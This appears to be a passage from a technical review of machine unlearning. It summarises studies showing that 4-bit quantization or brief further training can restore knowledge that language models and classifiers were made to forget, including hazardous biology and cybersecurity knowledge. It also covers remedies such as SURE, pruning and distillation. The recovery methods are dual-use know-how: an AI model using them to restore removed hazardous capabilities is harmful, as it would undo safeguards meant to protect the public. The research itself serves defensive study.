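| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
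| Ascent, with a KL term on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with a KL term on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, models unlearned with methods that try to preserve utility kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but this rose to 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding hardly changed the retrained model's score, so it doesn't create the knowledge, which must still have been in the unlearned models' weights.

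Quantization also restored utility. For ascent with a KL term, the score for retained knowledge rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. This would be expected if rounding had cancelled the whole edit, including the damage. GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced quantization methods, gave similar results on news articles.

This is good evidence that these particular models still held the removed knowledge. The explanation is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues infer from the low learning rates that the weight changes were small, rather than measuring them. They also write that a change has to exceed the step size to survive, which is too strict. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) correctly state that the weight has to cross a boundary between two rounding intervals. In the example, a weight that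 moves from 12 to 13 crosses the boundary at 12.5 and rounds to 25. If the weights are spread evenly across the intervals, changing each by 2 moves about 8% of them across a boundary. Some of the edit therefore survives, but only a test can show whether enough survives to keep the knowledge hidden.

The same paper reports runs without this failure. Its model trained with ascent and a KL term scored 0 for reciting *Harry Potter* at both full precision and 4 bits, and its score for knowledge of the books fell from 34.6 to 23.6. The danger therefore depends on the details of the unlearning run, so a developer who plans to quantize a model has to test the quantized version.

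Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that rounding can undo unlearning because of the shape of the loss around the unlearned model, not because that model is close to the original. Rounding nudges every weight slightly. If the loss near its lowest point is $\tfrac12 h d^2$, where $d$ is the size of the nudge and $h$ is the curvature, a nudge of 0.1 adds 0.005 when $h=1$ and 0.5 when $h=100$. In their example from MUSE's news articles, the forget loss curved much more sharply than the retain loss, so a nudge would undo the forgetting long before it damaged anything else. Both explanations may be partly right, since rounding can cancel an edit and also move the model out of a sharply curved minimum.

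### Unlearning that survives quantization

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, SURE, uses a larger learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. Wang and colleagues freeze the layers that matter least for forgetting and round the most sensitive weights during training, so that the model learns to forget in its rounded form. The table compares the two methods on MUSE's news articles, with every model at 4 bits.

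| Model at 4 bits | Forgotten knowledge (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Ascent with a KL term | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same, with SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same, with Wang and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| The same, with SURE | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| The same, with Wang and colleagues' method | 34.3 | 37.2 |

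Both remedies bring forgetting to the level of a retrained model, but the model clearly retains less knowledge. SURE can do worse than these averages suggest. In one version for *Harry Potter*, the model's score on a test of general facts fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues also say the method is highly sensitive to its settings.

Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and train low-rank adapters, which tolerate much larger learning rates, then merge the adapters into the weights before rounding. For NPO on *Harry Potter*, this raised utility at 4 bits from 50.2 to 58.1 and cut recitation from 41.2 to 20.3. It helped much less on news articles, where recitation scores at 4 bits stayed between 28 and 42, compared with 46 for the quantized original, so the models had not forgotten much in the first place.

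### What further training brings back

Relearning is the return of removed behaviour after further training. The clearest evidence comes from small image classifiers, because retraining them for comparison takes little compute. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used a range of methods to make a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A classifier retrained without those pictures gets slightly under half of them right. Several methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on them to about the same level, so by that measure they worked.

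Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned classifiers a little more, using only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The same extra training did not change the retrained classifier's accuracy on them. The information about the forgotten pictures must therefore have come from the unlearned classifiers' weights.

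This effect appeared only when the pictures were unusual. A retrained classifier still recognises typical aeroplanes, so there is nothing to forget or relearn. The result is therefore more relevant to memorised details than to knowledge a model could learn from many sources.

Methods that moved further from the original weights generally resisted relearning better. SCRUB was among the least resistant. It comes close to the principle of minimal change, since it keeps the KL divergence from the original model small on the retain set and makes it large on the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues also blended the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For SCRUB, the blends worked well at every proportion, but when the original was blended with the retrained classifier, accuracy collapsed partway between the two. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance more reliably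 than this loss of accuracy did.

They then designed methods to increase the distance from the original weights. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another rewards that distance directly. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but across all methods tested, the most resistant had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

A developer could also make the removal condition require that the behaviour stay away after further training. Tampering Attack Resistance, a method designed for language models, is meant to do this by simulating later training during unlearning and discouraging recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues applied it on top of three other methods, and it gave these classifiers no extra protection.

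### Which weights move

Distance alone can't explain resistance, because a model's weights can move a long way without it losing much knowledge. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which moved its weights by 404, hundreds of times further than in ordinary unlearning of the smaller Llama models. Yet accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model then appeared to resist relearning because it had lost almost nothing that further training could restore.

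Their alternative predictor, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), asks whether the change falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Each weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies an input $j$ from the previous layer. Let $a_j^f$ and $a_j^r$ be the strength of that input on forgotten and retained text. The weight's importance for each is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{a_j^f}{a_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{a_j^r}{a_j^f}$$

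With $D$ for the squared change in every weight, the score is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap at all.

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The input to the first is four times as strong on forgotten text as on retained text, and the input to the second is four times as strong on retained text as on forgotten text, so $F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $R=(0.25,\,4)$. Changing only the first weight, which is the one that matters for forgotten text, gives a FRAG of about 0.94, while changing both equally gives 0, however large the change.

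One reason to expect this score to predict resistance is that training adjusts a weight in proportion to the strength of its input. If an input is inactive on retained text, further training on that text doesn't change the weight, so an edit to it survives. The argument is weaker when the later training includes forgotten material, which makes those inputs active again.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested the score under that harder condition, on 30 unlearned language models. The rank correlation with the amount of forgotten text that came back was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. When they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. FRAG is better at separating targeted edits from diffuse ones than at ranking the diffuse ones, which all score close to zero.

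That unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning, zeroes a small share of the weights that matter most for the forget set. A penalty protects weights that matter for the retain set. The table shows results on TOFU for the one-billion-parameter Llama. Its three middle columns give extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model completes forgotten answers more readily.

| Model | Utility | After unlearning | After more training on retained data | After more training on both sets | Distance |
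|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | not reported |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Pruning, no retain penalty | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 112 |
| Pruning, with retain penalty | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 81 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights about equally far, but much more of the removed behaviour came back after RMU. Pruning was considerably more durable than NPO at the same utility. It did more damage to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where pruning without the penalty lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%.

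These results show that moving a model's weights far from the original is not enough to make it resistant. Every pruned model in the comparison moved much further than the models produced by ordinary methods, so the results don't show that a resistant model can stay close to the original weights.

### When collapse looks like resistance

A ruined model may also fail to relearn. To test for this, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same further training and measured how much accuracy on hazardous questions returned. Their framework, TRIAGE, sorts models by how much their Fisher information has changed on hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and unrelated text.

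| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, ascent with a retain term, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

A relearning test means little without knowing how much of the behaviour unlearning removed and how much utility remains. The collapsed and unchanged models would look the most secure from the last column alone, because the unchanged models had no lost accuracy to regain and the collapsed ones had lost too much general ability to regain a particular one.

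RMU regained 27 points, even though it was the only working method whose Fisher information changed more on hazardous text than on related harmless text. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that targeted changes last longer, but FRAG measures which weights moved, whereas TRIAGE measures how the model's sensitivity to its weights changed.

### The same outputs from different weights

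All the models so far started unlearning with the original weights, so their outputs and weights changed together. Distillation can separate these changes, because the student doesn't have to start from the original weights.

In experiments on small language models, two students learned to match the outputs of a teacher that had never trained on the unwanted material, and both ended with a KL divergence from it near zero. One student had started from the weights of a model trained on all the data, including the unwanted material, and the other from random weights. When trained further on the unwanted material, the first student quickly recovered the unwanted ability, while the second learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher.

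The two students behaved almost identically before the further training, so the difference in how they responded to it must come from their weights. A model built on the original weights is easy to turn back even if it perfectly imitates a retrained model's outputs. No removal condition based only on current outputs can detect this.

In practice a developer has no such teacher, but can first remove the behaviour with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns to behave like the unlearned model without inheriting the weights that still hold the suppressed knowledge. A version that takes less compute starts from a copy of the unlearned model with random noise mixed into its weights. More noise makes the behaviour harder to restore, but repairing the damage then takes more training.

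In tests on small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division, the strongest setting of this lower-compute version produced models as durable as those retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Even light damage noticeably improved resistance for Korean, but arithmetic needed much heavier damage before resistance improved meaningfully.

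Results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, an existing two-billion-parameter model. Distillation made the removal of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge more durable, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original training, so longer training might repair more of the loss.

Most of the cost of retraining is a lot to spend on removing one behaviour. The expense is easier to justify when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to save running costs, because the only extra work is to unlearn first.

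The objection therefore depends on whether "close" refers to the model's weights or its outputs. It is serious for a method like Selective Amnesia, which penalises weight changes, because staying near the original weights makes relearning easy. It fails if only the outputs must stay close, because a network that never held the removed knowledge can produce the closest distribution without the behaviour as well as an edited copy of the original can.

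A fresh network trained by distillation, however, learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training prompts. If those prompts include no Welsh, the network may not learn Welsh, whereas an edited copy of the original model may retain it even if nobody tests for it, because the weights that produce it are still there. The original weights preserve untested abilities for the same reason that they preserve removed ones, so a developer who discards them needs a much broader set of prompts to keep the outputs close to the original model's.

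### Image generators

There is much less evidence on relearning in image generators. Mandal and Gottwald gave unlearned models a few examples of the forgotten class and compared how fast they learned it with how fast a retrained model did. Models that had forgotten the digit 1 regained it at no more than about a third of the retrained model's rate, but those that had forgotten male faces regained them at 1.3 to 1.5 times that rate. The faster relearning suggests that the faces were still encoded in the weights.

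Each figure comes from a single run on a small model. The digit result also includes a gradient-ascent model that regained nothing, but that model had collapsed. If an unlearned model learns a digit more slowly than a model that has never seen it, this does not clearly prove removal, because unlearning may only have made the model harder to train.

Removed behaviour can return to a text-to-image model without anyone trying to restore it, as the first erased style gradually did under SalUn. Mandal and Gottwald remark that ESD was "particularly resistant" to relearning in their experiments on a larger diffusion model. They give no figures, and they did not compare the results with a retrained model because retraining would have cost too much.
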